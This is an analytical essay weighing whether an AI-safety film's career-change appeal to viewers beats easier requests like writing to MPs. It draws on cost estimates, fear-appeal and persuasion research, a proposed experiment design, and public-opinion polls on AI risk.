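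Suppose that one view in a million leads to a switch into AI safety work. Nobody has measured the true rate, and this one is only an assumption. The *AI 2027* film would then have produced about nine switches by December 2025:

8,900,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 9

$160,000 ÷ 8.9 ≈ $18,000 per switch

That is about the same as the twelve-week stipend MATS pays one fellow, not counting housing and meals. The Grok film cost more and reached fewer people, so at the same rate it would have produced about three career switches at $64,000 each. If the true rate were one in ten million, the *AI 2027* film would have produced one switch for around $180,000, and at one in a hundred thousand it would have produced 89 for $1,800 each. An organisation that doesn't know which of these rates is closest knows very little about its cost-effectiveness, even if it counts its views carefully.

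The charity's job board gives some idea of whether one in a million is reasonable. According to 80,000 Hours, people clicked on vacancies there 961,519 times in 2024. The charity knew of 142 placements, and the true number may have been up to three times as high, so each placement took roughly 2,300 to 6,800 clicks. To produce nine placements, the film would have had to send the board about 20,000 to 61,000 clicks, or 0.2% to 0.7% of its views. That isn't absurd, but it assumes that the film's viewers are as well qualified as people who went looking for a job. Many of the placements were also outside AI, and some were volunteering. One in a million is probably generous for the job board alone, though viewers could also enter the field through courses or by applying directly.

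Not every switch is a gain, either. Some of the nine would have found the field without the film. Others would take limited places that someone almost as good would have filled. If only three of the nine added anything, the cost would be about $53,000 each.

80,000 Hours tracks placements better for its headhunting than for its film. Its review for 2025 reports 15 cases by the middle of the year in which an employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it was not otherwise considering. De Santis (2026) reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the service had helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026. A few staff with a database have therefore produced more identifiable placements than the film is guessed to have produced. The film may still have led to more, but to find out, the charity would have to ask new hires what they had watched.

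### What people remember about how they joined

Surveys of people who already belong to the movement look like an easier way to judge an appeal, but they can't be used to measure how many people it put off, or how many heard it for each one who joined. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 34% named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. That makes the charity look very effective, but the sample leaves out anyone who read the same career guide, felt useless and never came back. Most members of the movement also first encountered 80,000 Hours when it was writing for ambitious graduates.

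Surveys about AI safety have similar problems. AI Safety Support, an organisation for people trying to enter the field, surveyed them about what help they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of the AI Safety Support survey said it had been shared as widely as possible and that, judging by when responses arrived, about half probably came from Robert Miles's audience. A survey that a popular YouTuber shares with his viewers will overstate how many people in the field watch him. The organiser also remembered that many applicants wanted help that already existed, but could only put the proportion between 20% and 70%. Respondents may not be much more precise when recalling a video that changed their minds five years earlier.

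Miles's rating depended heavily on what people remembered. When Abramovitch and Chen asked people to name AI safety communicators, nearly everyone thought of Miles first, and a few said they had careers in the field partly because of his videos. Abramovitch and Chen therefore rated his audience at 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. Trazzi objected that people remember Miles because he was the earliest and shows his face on camera. Both explanations could be true. Miles has made videos for about ten years, and his first viewers had to look for a subject that hardly anybody discussed, so many of them were probably already inclined towards a career in it. The ten million views of the *AI 2027* film came from a very different audience, for whom a rate based on Miles's early viewers would be far too high.

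80,000 Hours' experience with advertising is another reason for caution. Between 2023 and mid-2025, the charity spent $4.8 million on marketing that reached hundreds of millions of people. Its newsletter subscribers doubled, from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later, and it says that results on average met or exceeded its expectations. The numbers it could see looked good throughout, and it cut the budget only when its 2025 analysis found too few promising users for the money. It has not said how many career changes the advertisements produced.

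The charity moved its effort towards video, where the figures it can measure also look good. Film has advantages over advertising. YouTube distributed the *AI 2027* film for free, and someone who watches ten minutes about AI has presumably taken in more than someone who scrolls past an advertisement. But views and subscribers had just proved to be poor evidence that advertisements worked, so it would be odd to rely on them to judge films.

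### When discouraged viewers cancel the gain

Asking many viewers to change careers in order to reach a few is harmless as long as the rest don't conclude that AI safety has no use for them. If enough of them lose interest, the field could gain a few workers but lose wider public support. The calculation of nine careers doesn't account for this possibility. At least one commenter on Messinger and Floyd's launch post was already concerned with how to "relieve the doomerism", though a single comment can't show how common the feeling was.

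To include discouraged viewers, let one switch be worth W letters to a representative, and let L be the number of letters lost per view because the career appeal persuaded people that they had nothing to offer. Then:

net gain per view, in letters = (W ÷ 1,000,000) − L

The appeal breaks even when the two terms are equal. If one career change is worth 10,000 letters, the appeal breaks even when one view in a hundred results in one fewer letter.

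| Letters one switch is worth | Value of the film's switches, in letters | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,900 | 1 lost letter per 1,000 views |
| 10,000 | 89,000 | 1 lost letter per 100 views |
| 100,000 | 890,000 | 1 lost letter per 10 views |

ControlAI's British campaign suggests a range for W. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. If emails won 5 to 10 of those signatures, each one took 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the rest came through meetings with about three full-time advisers, who persuaded roughly half of the politicians they briefed. Over sixteen months, each adviser won about 30 signatures a year, which would have taken 30,000 to 60,000 emails. ControlAI also had researchers, media staff and people working in other countries. Dividing the credit equally among its whole staff of 9 to 15 makes a year of one person's work worth about 6,000 to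 20,000 emails.

This exchange rate is crude. It counts only signatures, comes from allies of the campaign, and ignores the chance that fifty emails make a politician more willing to take a meeting. Most people in AI safety don't brief politicians, and nobody knows how many signatures a year of alignment research is worth. W should also be higher because a career lasts more than a year, but lower because a new recruit often displaces another candidate. Still, if W is close to 10,000, the career appeal can be worthwhile even if it discourages many viewers.

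The case for asking many to reach a few can withstand more discouragement than the table suggests, because an appeal can only prevent letters that people would otherwise have written. Under the Rational Animations video, emails came to less than 0.15% of views. If viewers of the *AI 2027* film wrote at a similar rate, they would have written at most about 13,000 letters. Nine career switches would outweigh losing all of those letters if each switch was worth at least 1,500.

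The case against the appeal is stronger over a longer period. Suppose the care worker decides that AI is a matter for experts. He may then ignore a petition next spring, a volunteer at his door in the autumn, and the subject when he votes. If each discouraged viewer would eventually have done ten small things, each as valuable as a letter, then at a W of 10,000 the break-even point falls from one discouraged viewer per hundred views to one per thousand. Since no more than a third of views lasted until the request, that is still at least three per thousand views in which someone heard it. Whether a career appeal puts off that many people depends on their reactions, which view counts and emails don't measure. The calculation also leaves out distress, which matters even when the person would never have written to anyone.

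So far the comparison has been between the career appeal and no request, but 80,000 Hours could also have used the closing minutes to ask for something easier. If Floyd had been as insistent as Siliconversations and got the same response, viewers would have sent about 220,000 emails. Nine careers would match that only if each were worth 25,000 emails, which is more than the British estimate for a year's work by an average member of ControlAI's staff but less than the estimate for one of its advisers. With a response like Rational Animations', each career would need to be worth only 1,500 emails. The larger figure is hard to believe for a general audience, and a 34-minute story can't be entirely about sending an email. But the comparison is close enough that a different guess about the rate of switching would reverse it. At one switch per ten million views, a career would have to be worth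 ten times as many emails in each case.

### Whether to ask for votes instead

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence would object to measuring career changes and letters to MPs on the same scale. They think the danger will end only when governments prohibit the technology, and that no number of researchers can substitute for a ban. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, argues that countries will accept the burdens of an international agreement only if their politicians and voters understand the threat, and that almost none of them do yet. On this view, the administrator's ignorance of the threat is the problem, so telling her about it and asking her to write to her MP is the main work, not a lesser option for people who can't work in AI safety.

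They also think the field has already tried recruiting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent most of a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions, creating a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of former marketers, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their worries about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and co-author of *AI 2027*, told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. A career appeal that sends people to work at those companies could make this worse, whereas the care worker can speak without offending an employer in the industry.

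The number of people who write to MPs may also matter more than the break-even calculation allows. The calculation values every letter equally, but an MP who can ignore the first fifty letters on a subject may not dare to ignore the next five hundred. The best precedent in lgonza's comparison of British campaigns is The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth began in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the government announced a climate bill within eighteen months. It became law in 2008. AI campaigners have particular reason to want that kind of pressure because they can't match the industry's access to ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 recorded meetings between British ministers and AI companies or their allies over about fifteen months, and roughly one with ControlAI.

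In the same comparison, Greenpeace had less encouraging results. It knocked on 50,000 doors for its Climate Vote project and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but candidates received only 10,315 emails. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, a coalition of more than a hundred organisations, and a public that already accepted that the climate was changing. ControlAI started with none of these, and its success owes more to three people working full-time than to the thousands who wrote in.

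Those three jobs count as AI safety work and need no technical training, so the campaigners' best results partly support the career appeal, or at least a version that sends people into politics rather than research. ControlAI wants to open in every G7 country where it isn't yet present, and will have to hire people to do so. Those hires will have an easier time in meetings if voters have written first.

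A film-maker can make both requests, as 80,000 Hours does in the links under its film, but can't give them equal emphasis. The two audiences also need different films. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew little more than 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. Campaigners need that sort of reach because they want as many constituents in as many constituencies as possible, but recruiters don't. If 80,000 Hours mainly wants experienced managers and senior researchers, it might find more of them among 50,000 professionals than among ten million general viewers, and it would ask far fewer people to do something they can't.

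## Controlled experiments on demanding requests and sense of efficacy

A search found no experiment in which researchers showed people the same warning about AI with and without a career appeal, then measured how able they felt to help or what they did. An unpublished one may exist, but for now the evidence has to come from research on other requests and other dangers.

The most useful indirect evidence comes from experiments that vary how much researchers ask of people, even if the subject is climate change or a trip to the zoo. Most experiments with warnings about AI are less useful because they don't ask people to do anything.

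### Requests to change how one lives

Advice to change one's own behaviour can make people less willing to take other kinds of action too. Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland (2020) tested this in an online experiment about climate change with 1,915 Americans. Some read recommendations to change their personal behaviour, while others read recommendations for new laws. The personal recommendations made people less willing to act themselves or support candidates who favoured climate action, less convinced that climate change was speeding up, and less trusting of climate scientists.

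This is the closest to direct evidence against the career appeal, because the request also put people off actions it hadn't asked for. Participants who disliked being told how to live became less willing to vote for something, which takes almost no effort. The care worker might react to a career appeal in the same way. Solution aversion also predicts the drop in belief.

But the comparison has limits. Americans have been told for decades to drive less, and many take it as blame, whereas Floyd offers help to viewers who can see where they might fit in. Palm and her colleagues also measured what people said they would do right after reading, not how they later voted.

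A much larger climate study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) did measure effort. It tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, who could then do a tedious on-screen task that funded the planting of real trees. Frightening or saddening people made them about 12% more willing to share information about climate change, but none of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it. One of the eleven gave examples of successful collective action, so evidence that groups can succeed did not produce more effort. The task took only a few minutes and demanded far less than a career change does.

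Moving people doesn't necessarily get them to act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from 2050, sent by an imagined stranger or by their own child. Parents who read a letter felt more concern for future generations than those who read the report, but they were no more likely to support climate policies. The child's letter raised the share of parents who donated a 50-cent bonus to plant trees by an estimated 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 10. Both letters also made parents think a good climate outcome was less likely, and a film that spends half an hour on catastrophe might make its viewers more pessimistic too.

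Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only the 1,654 parents, out of 2,422, who read about both futures. That left 659 in the report group but only 480 in the group with the child's letter, so more parents probably stopped reading in that group. If the parents who kept reading were more interested than those who stopped, the lack of effect is even more discouraging.

### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

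Far more experiments test frightening messages about health. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments by putting them on a common scale, usually d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). At d = 0.2, a random person from the treated group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing.

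Witte, whose model predicts that fear backfires on people who feel unable to act, published a meta-analysis with Mike Allen in 2000. They found that statements about efficacy made messages more persuasive, with effects on behaviour of d = 0.26 for response efficacy and d = 0.25 for self-efficacy. They concluded that fear appeals work only alongside such statements. Shankaran and colleagues cite them for the stronger claim that too much fear without a way to cope can have the opposite effect. But when Witte and Allen tested fear and efficacy together, they counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either type of statement, so they could not tell which type mattered.

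In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok thought that earlier reviewers had been too lenient. Peters later explained on Sciencer (2016) that those reviewers had included studies that could not answer the question. His team accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did, and six qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). The team advised campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised efficacy.

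Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, by contrast, included as many studies as they could. They combined 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.29. The effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and still 0.21 for messages without one. They looked for conditions under which fear appeals backfired and found none. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

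The two later teams disagree about whether fear without a sense of efficacy has no effect or only a weaker one, but neither found that it usually does harm. They disagree partly because Tannenbaum's team averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour, while Peters's team counted only behaviour, which is harder to change.

The two teams also meant different things by a lack of efficacy. Tannenbaum's team recorded whether the message contained an efficacy statement, but people who read an AIDS leaflet without one may already know how to use a condom. Peters's team chose experiments in which researchers had deliberately made efficacy higher for some people than for others. This is closer to the care worker's position, although his problem is more serious than those either team studied, because he actually can't do what the film asks.

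*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. It separated messages that say nothing about people's ability from messages that discourage them. One of the discouraging messages warned readers that it would be "pretty difficult" to admit their problem to a stranger.

| Meta-analysis | What the message said about efficacy | Effect of fear (d) |
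|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | High efficacy | 0.31 |
| Peters and colleagues | Low efficacy | None detected |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any efficacy statement | 0.43 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | No efficacy statement | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The action works | 0.35 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | You can do it | 0.29 |
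| Bigsby and Albarracín | Nothing about whether you can | 0.31 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | It will be hard for you | 0.09 |

The last figure suggests that fear has almost no effect on people who hear that the action will be difficult. It rests on ten comparisons with 575 people, and the difference was not reliable once Bigsby and Albarracín analysed all the kinds of efficacy information together. It is still the best available guess about how the care worker would respond, and it implies that a frightening film with a career appeal would have almost no effect on him, good or bad.

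The other surprise is that telling people an action works added to a message's effect, but telling them they can do it didn't. If this holds for AI, Wiblin's explanation of why politicians respond to letters should persuade more people than a reminder that a letter takes 60 seconds. But researchers have rarely studied self-efficacy by itself. Of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used, only one, an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux (1987), varied it independently of response efficacy. Tannenbaum's team calculated that the threatening message in that experiment had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy information, −0.11 with encouragement about ability alone, and 1.22 with both kinds of efficacy information. No theory predicts this pattern, and much of it is probably chance, because each figure comes from 40 women.

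### Agreeing to a request and carrying it out

The care worker might also refuse the career change and then agree to something smaller. In the original door-in-the-face experiment, Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Among other students who heard only the zoo request, 17% agreed. In a third group, who heard both requests and could choose between them, 25% agreed to the zoo trip.

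That last result is the reason to doubt that a menu of actions would get much of the benefit, but each group had just 24 students, so the gap between 50% and 25% was six people. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Germany with about 400 people. About half agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with about a third of those who heard only the smaller one. So the effect seems real, though smaller than it first looked.

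Thomas Feeley and colleagues (2012) combined 35 years of door-in-the-face experiments and found that the technique reliably increased agreement, but found no reliable increase in the number of people who did what they had agreed to do. An adviser who used it on the telephone might persuade many people to promise to write to an MP, but fewer might send a letter.

Research on fear appeals also rarely measures behaviour. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and reports mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw a version without the fear appeal.

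*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured action among 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while the others discussed a non-political topic. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

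Persuasion had much less effect on acts that took effort. Participants in the first experiment could raise money by clicking the screen up to 100 times, and the persuaded group averaged only 2.3 more clicks than the others. Without the petition on child poverty, that difference was no longer reliable.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of persuading people. One strategy explained what impact signing would have, which is close to response efficacy. Another, called commitment escalation, presumably worked up from small commitments to larger ones, the reverse of door-in-the-face. All eight strategies increased signatures, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. Giving people facts about the issue increased signatures the least, although it was one of the best ways to change their opinions.

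The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, but the study compared only eight strategies and could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Persuasion changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but produced signatures mainly among people who already agreed. A film may therefore convince a sceptic without getting her to act that evening, while a viewer who is already worried may be ready to act as soon as somebody asks for something he can do.

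### What experiments with AI warnings measured

Most researchers who test warnings about AI measure only opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people at Harvard, taken in March 2026 before and after Soares spoke about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares talked for about 13 minutes and took questions from Kestin for about 35, then from the audience. Among the 89 people whose surveys could be matched, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

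Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn a lay audience, but there was no control group. Part of the rise could come from answering the same question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

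Kestin and Soares didn't ask people what they thought they could do about the danger, or whether they did anything. People's confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, but someone can become surer that disaster is coming while feeling less able to prevent it.

Reported effects are even larger when studies ask people whether a text has changed their minds. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short pieces about catastrophic risk, then asked whether it had affected their concern. After about three minutes, 79% said they were more concerned and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the four pieces were too small to distinguish from chance. Twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text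 for comparison.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment that shows why such a comparison matters. American adults who read that AI was developing rapidly expected automation somewhat sooner, but their policy preferences hardly changed. This may differ from Wilson's result partly because losing a job is less frightening than extinction, and partly because the experiment compared people's answers rather than asking them whether they felt persuaded.

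*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings might mobilise people. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers interpret this as a ranking of what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. But a forced choice ranks some message last even if every message works, and participants had no petition to sign. The researchers partly explain the poor result for existential risk with terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death. Tannenbaum's team tested several of that theory's predictions across 248 samples and found support for none.

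In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people who worried about losing their jobs to AI rarely thought of political action and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. A career appeal could reinforce that feeling, since it also asks people to respond to AI by changing their own working lives.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is based on focus groups in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. The tests had no control group. The consultancy recommends starting with present harms, such as lost jobs and damage to children, and leaving catastrophe until last. By contrast, *AI 2027* is almost entirely about catastrophe.

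Among AI experiments, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring self-efficacy. The researchers gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a fuller explanation of the risks of asking a chatbot about their health. The fuller explanation lowered trust (d = −0.45), but on average it did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. People who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. The study measured knowledge of AI with only two questions, and choosing whether to consult a chatbot is a smaller decision than changing careers. But if a film about extinction has a similar effect, it could make a software engineer feel more capable while only worrying a care worker.

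*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) is a registered trial in which people receive information about how AI may affect the job market, then report which fields they would like to study or work in. It could show how easily a short text changes career plans, though the participants will be thinking about their own prospects rather than about preventing a disaster.

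### How much carries over to a career change

| Evidence, closest first | What it shares with a career appeal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Palm and colleagues on climate advice | A personal request, and its effect on other kinds of action | A smaller sacrifice, and only stated willingness |
| Fear appeals that stress difficulty | A frightening message to people who doubt their ability | The action is hard but possible |
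| Vlasceanu and colleagues on climate action | A real task that takes effort | Minutes of work rather than years |
| Door-in-the-face experiments | A request that nearly everyone refuses | No danger, and a person asking face to face |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Real political acts | Cheap acts that almost anyone can do |
| Zhou and colleagues | A warning about AI, with results split by knowledge | A decision about using chatbots |
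| Tests of messages about AI catastrophe | The same danger | Usually no request, and no measure of action |

The most obvious difference is the effort required. Tannenbaum's team found that fear appeals had about twice the effect on one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated (effect size 0.43), as on repeated ones, such as exercising (0.21). Changing careers is harder than taking up exercise. If the effect keeps shrinking as the required effort rises, the career appeal will persuade few people, even among those who could follow it.

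Most of this research also assumes that everyone can do what they are asked to do. A nurse can easily and truthfully tell almost anyone that they are able to get a vaccine, but 80,000 Hours can't honestly tell the care worker that he is able to become a safety researcher this year. It can raise his self-efficacy only by asking him to do something else, and fear-appeal researchers rarely test whether a different request would work better.

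These studies also measure the wrong outcome for this purpose. Vaccination researchers count someone who ignores the advice as a failure, and don't usually ask whether he then becomes less likely to wash his hands. Nobody expects the care worker to change careers, so the relevant outcome is whether he donates, votes or writes to his MP afterwards. That makes the experiment by Palm and her colleagues more useful here than its modest size suggests.

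No individual can escape an AI catastrophe by acting alone. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for fear appeals about environmental and social problems, compared with 0.52 for vaccines, disease and weight. Tannenbaum's team estimated 0.24 for environmental and social problems, but with a wide margin of error. Results from health campaigns therefore probably overstate how effective it is to frighten people about AI.

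### An experiment that would answer the question

The missing experiment needs three versions of one film. One would end with the warning alone, one with an appeal to change careers, and one with a menu of actions. To keep the endings equally long, the warning-only version could close with a neutral recap of the story. A fourth version that only asks viewers to write a letter would test whether a menu works better than a single easy request, but three versions are enough to begin with.

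Before the film, researchers would record each person's job, technical skills, savings and caring duties. Afterwards they would ask how likely and how serious each person thinks the danger is, whether safety work or political pressure would reduce it, and whether voters acting together could succeed. They would need two questions about self-efficacy, one about working in AI safety and one about helping in any way, because a fall in the second would be much more worrying.

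The experiment should also give everyone a chance to act. Counting only letters to representatives would give the menu an unfair advantage, because only that ending mentions them. The researchers could instead offer all three groups the same opportunities after the questions, including one that no ending mentions, such as donating part of the payment for taking part. A second survey some weeks later would show whether people had talked to friends, read more or avoided the subject. To avoid the problem with the climate letters, the researchers should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who stop watching.

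The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, this requires about 390 people per ending:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 392

A difference of 0.2 is a sensible target because Bigsby and Albarracín found a gap of about that size between discouraging people about their ability and saying nothing about it.

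But an average over all viewers could hide the result that matters most. Suppose the career appeal raises self-efficacy by 0.1 among people with technical skills and lowers it by 0.1 among everyone else. If the two groups are the same size, the average change is zero. Detecting the difference of 0.2 between them takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.2, because splitting the sample in half doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. If only one viewer in ten is technical, as might happen with a sample of the general public, researchers need even more people, so they should recruit extra technical participants.

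| What the researchers want to detect | People per ending | Total for three endings |
|---|---|---|
| An average difference of 0.2 | 390 | 1,200 |
| A difference of 0.2 between effects on technical and non-technical people, in equal numbers | 1,570 | 4,700 |
| The same, with one technical person in ten | 4,360 | 13,100 |
| A fall from 5% to 4% in the share who write a letter | 6,740 | 20,200 |

The last row, a loss of one letter per hundred people, matters most when weighing new careers against lost letters. An experiment with 390 people per ending could not detect a loss that small. It could show whether people feel less able to help, which would be a warning sign, but not whether the appeal does more harm than good.

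The experiment would cost less than the $160,000 that 80,000 Hours spent on the *AI 2027* film. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 people to take a three-minute survey, or roughly 52 cents per person per minute. At that rate, a 34-minute film and ten minutes of questions would cost about $23 a person. The smallest version would cost about $27,000, and the version with 4,700 people about $108,000. A ten-minute cut of the film would be much cheaper and closer to the length that the average viewer watches.

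For the largest version, the charity could randomly assign its newsletter subscribers to receive films with different endings. This would cost very little, and the charity could record who clicked, signed up for a course or wrote a letter. But subscribers are not a typical lay audience, so the charity would still need to recruit people like the care worker separately.

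## Surveys and first-person accounts of being asked

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence of how people respond to such a request comes from opinion polls and from viewers who have described their own reactions. Pollsters reach people like the care worker, but mostly ask them what they fear and what governments should do. Viewers who describe their reactions publicly tend to be interested in AI safety already.

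### What people think they can influence

Worry about AI catastrophe is common in the United States. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% of adults are very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Someone could hold both opinions and still think nothing she does will make a difference.

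Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that it is essential to know whether people feel they influence AI's development, but none of their tables covers this question.

Four other surveys come closer. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 American adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) reports a survey from that autumn that asked 2,000 American adults whether "superhuman" AI would be developed or prevented. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

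The remaining two surveys are about governments. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,119 American adults, and The Next Web (2026) reports what they thought of the government's ability to regulate AI.

| Survey | What people judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues | Their own control over whether AI is used in their lives | 57% little or none, 30% some, 13% quite a bit or a great deal |
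| Bryson Gillette | Whether superhuman AI will be developed | 67% developed, 23% prevented, 11% not sure |
| Pew Research Center | The US government's ability to regulate AI effectively | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Stone | The UK government's ability to control AI | 80% distrust it, 18% trust it |

The 57% figure from Kennedy and colleagues is the easiest to misuse. It is about AI in daily life, such as whether an employer uses it to screen job applications, and people can feel powerless over that without feeling powerless over catastrophe. The hospital administrator may have no say in which scheduling software her hospital buys, yet believe that British voters could get superintelligence banned. Conversely, a man who has switched off every AI feature on his phone may see no way to stop a company in California from building something that kills him. So the 57% figure doesn't show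 that most Americans feel helpless about extinction, and neither does the finding in the same survey that 61% want more control over how AI is used in their lives.

When people talk about losing control to AI, they often seem to mean work and money. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster reports that voters worry somewhat more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, say respondents saw AI as something that happens to them, "a disempowering situation". They give no percentage, and the worries they discuss most are about jobs and relationships.

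In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% of Americans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it would be that risky for them personally. An AI that killed everyone would be as dangerous to each respondent as to society, so many respondents were probably thinking of other harms.

The question in Bryson Gillette's survey is the closest to catastrophe. Only 23% expected superhuman AI to be prevented, and some of them thought the technology would fall short rather than that a government would step in. But expecting something isn't the same as feeling unable to stop it, since a person who wants superhuman AI may cheerfully predict that it will arrive. In the same survey, 64% thought it should never be developed, or only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. At least 31% of adults must therefore both hold that view and expect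 it to be developed anyway:

64% + 67% − 100% = 31%

Some of those people may expect developers to make it safe first. The rest come closest to resignation, which a career appeal might relieve or deepen.

People who knew more about AI were more likely to expect superhuman AI to be developed. Of those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 77% expected it, compared with 54% of those who scored lowest. A film that teaches viewers about AI might therefore make them more fatalistic, though the survey compared different people, so it isn't evidence that learning changed anyone's mind. The pattern was reversed for self-rated knowledge. Of people who called themselves advanced or expert, 36% expected superhuman AI to be prevented, the highest share of any self-rated group.

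### Distrust of the governments that letters are meant to move

People who write to their MP about AI need to believe that the government could control it if it tried. In Britain, 85% of adults want stronger laws to make AI safe and 80% distrust the government's ability to control it, so at least 65% hold both opinions. Many of them may see a 60-second message to their MP as an appeal to someone who can't help.

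Stone interprets the distrust differently, arguing that people consider government competent enough to act but think the industry has too much influence over it. If he is right, pressure from voters is a sensible remedy, and distrust gives people a reason to write. Chioma, a policy researcher in one of his five focus groups, said that giving up on rules because one has given up on government "would be surrender", since only government can make the rules and people have to demand that it become capable of making them.

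Distrust doesn't necessarily make people passive, either. According to Stone's analysis, voters who have left the Labour Party are more worried about AI than those who stayed. Those who still trust the state to act tend to move to the Greens, while those without that trust tend to move to Reform UK. People choose parties for many reasons besides AI, but these voters still have opinions about who should govern.

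It is less clear that people would do much about AI in particular. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues by how much they cared. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) also concludes that Americans want a voice in how AI develops. Wanting a voice takes no effort, though, and people who rank AI last will probably spend their free time on something else.

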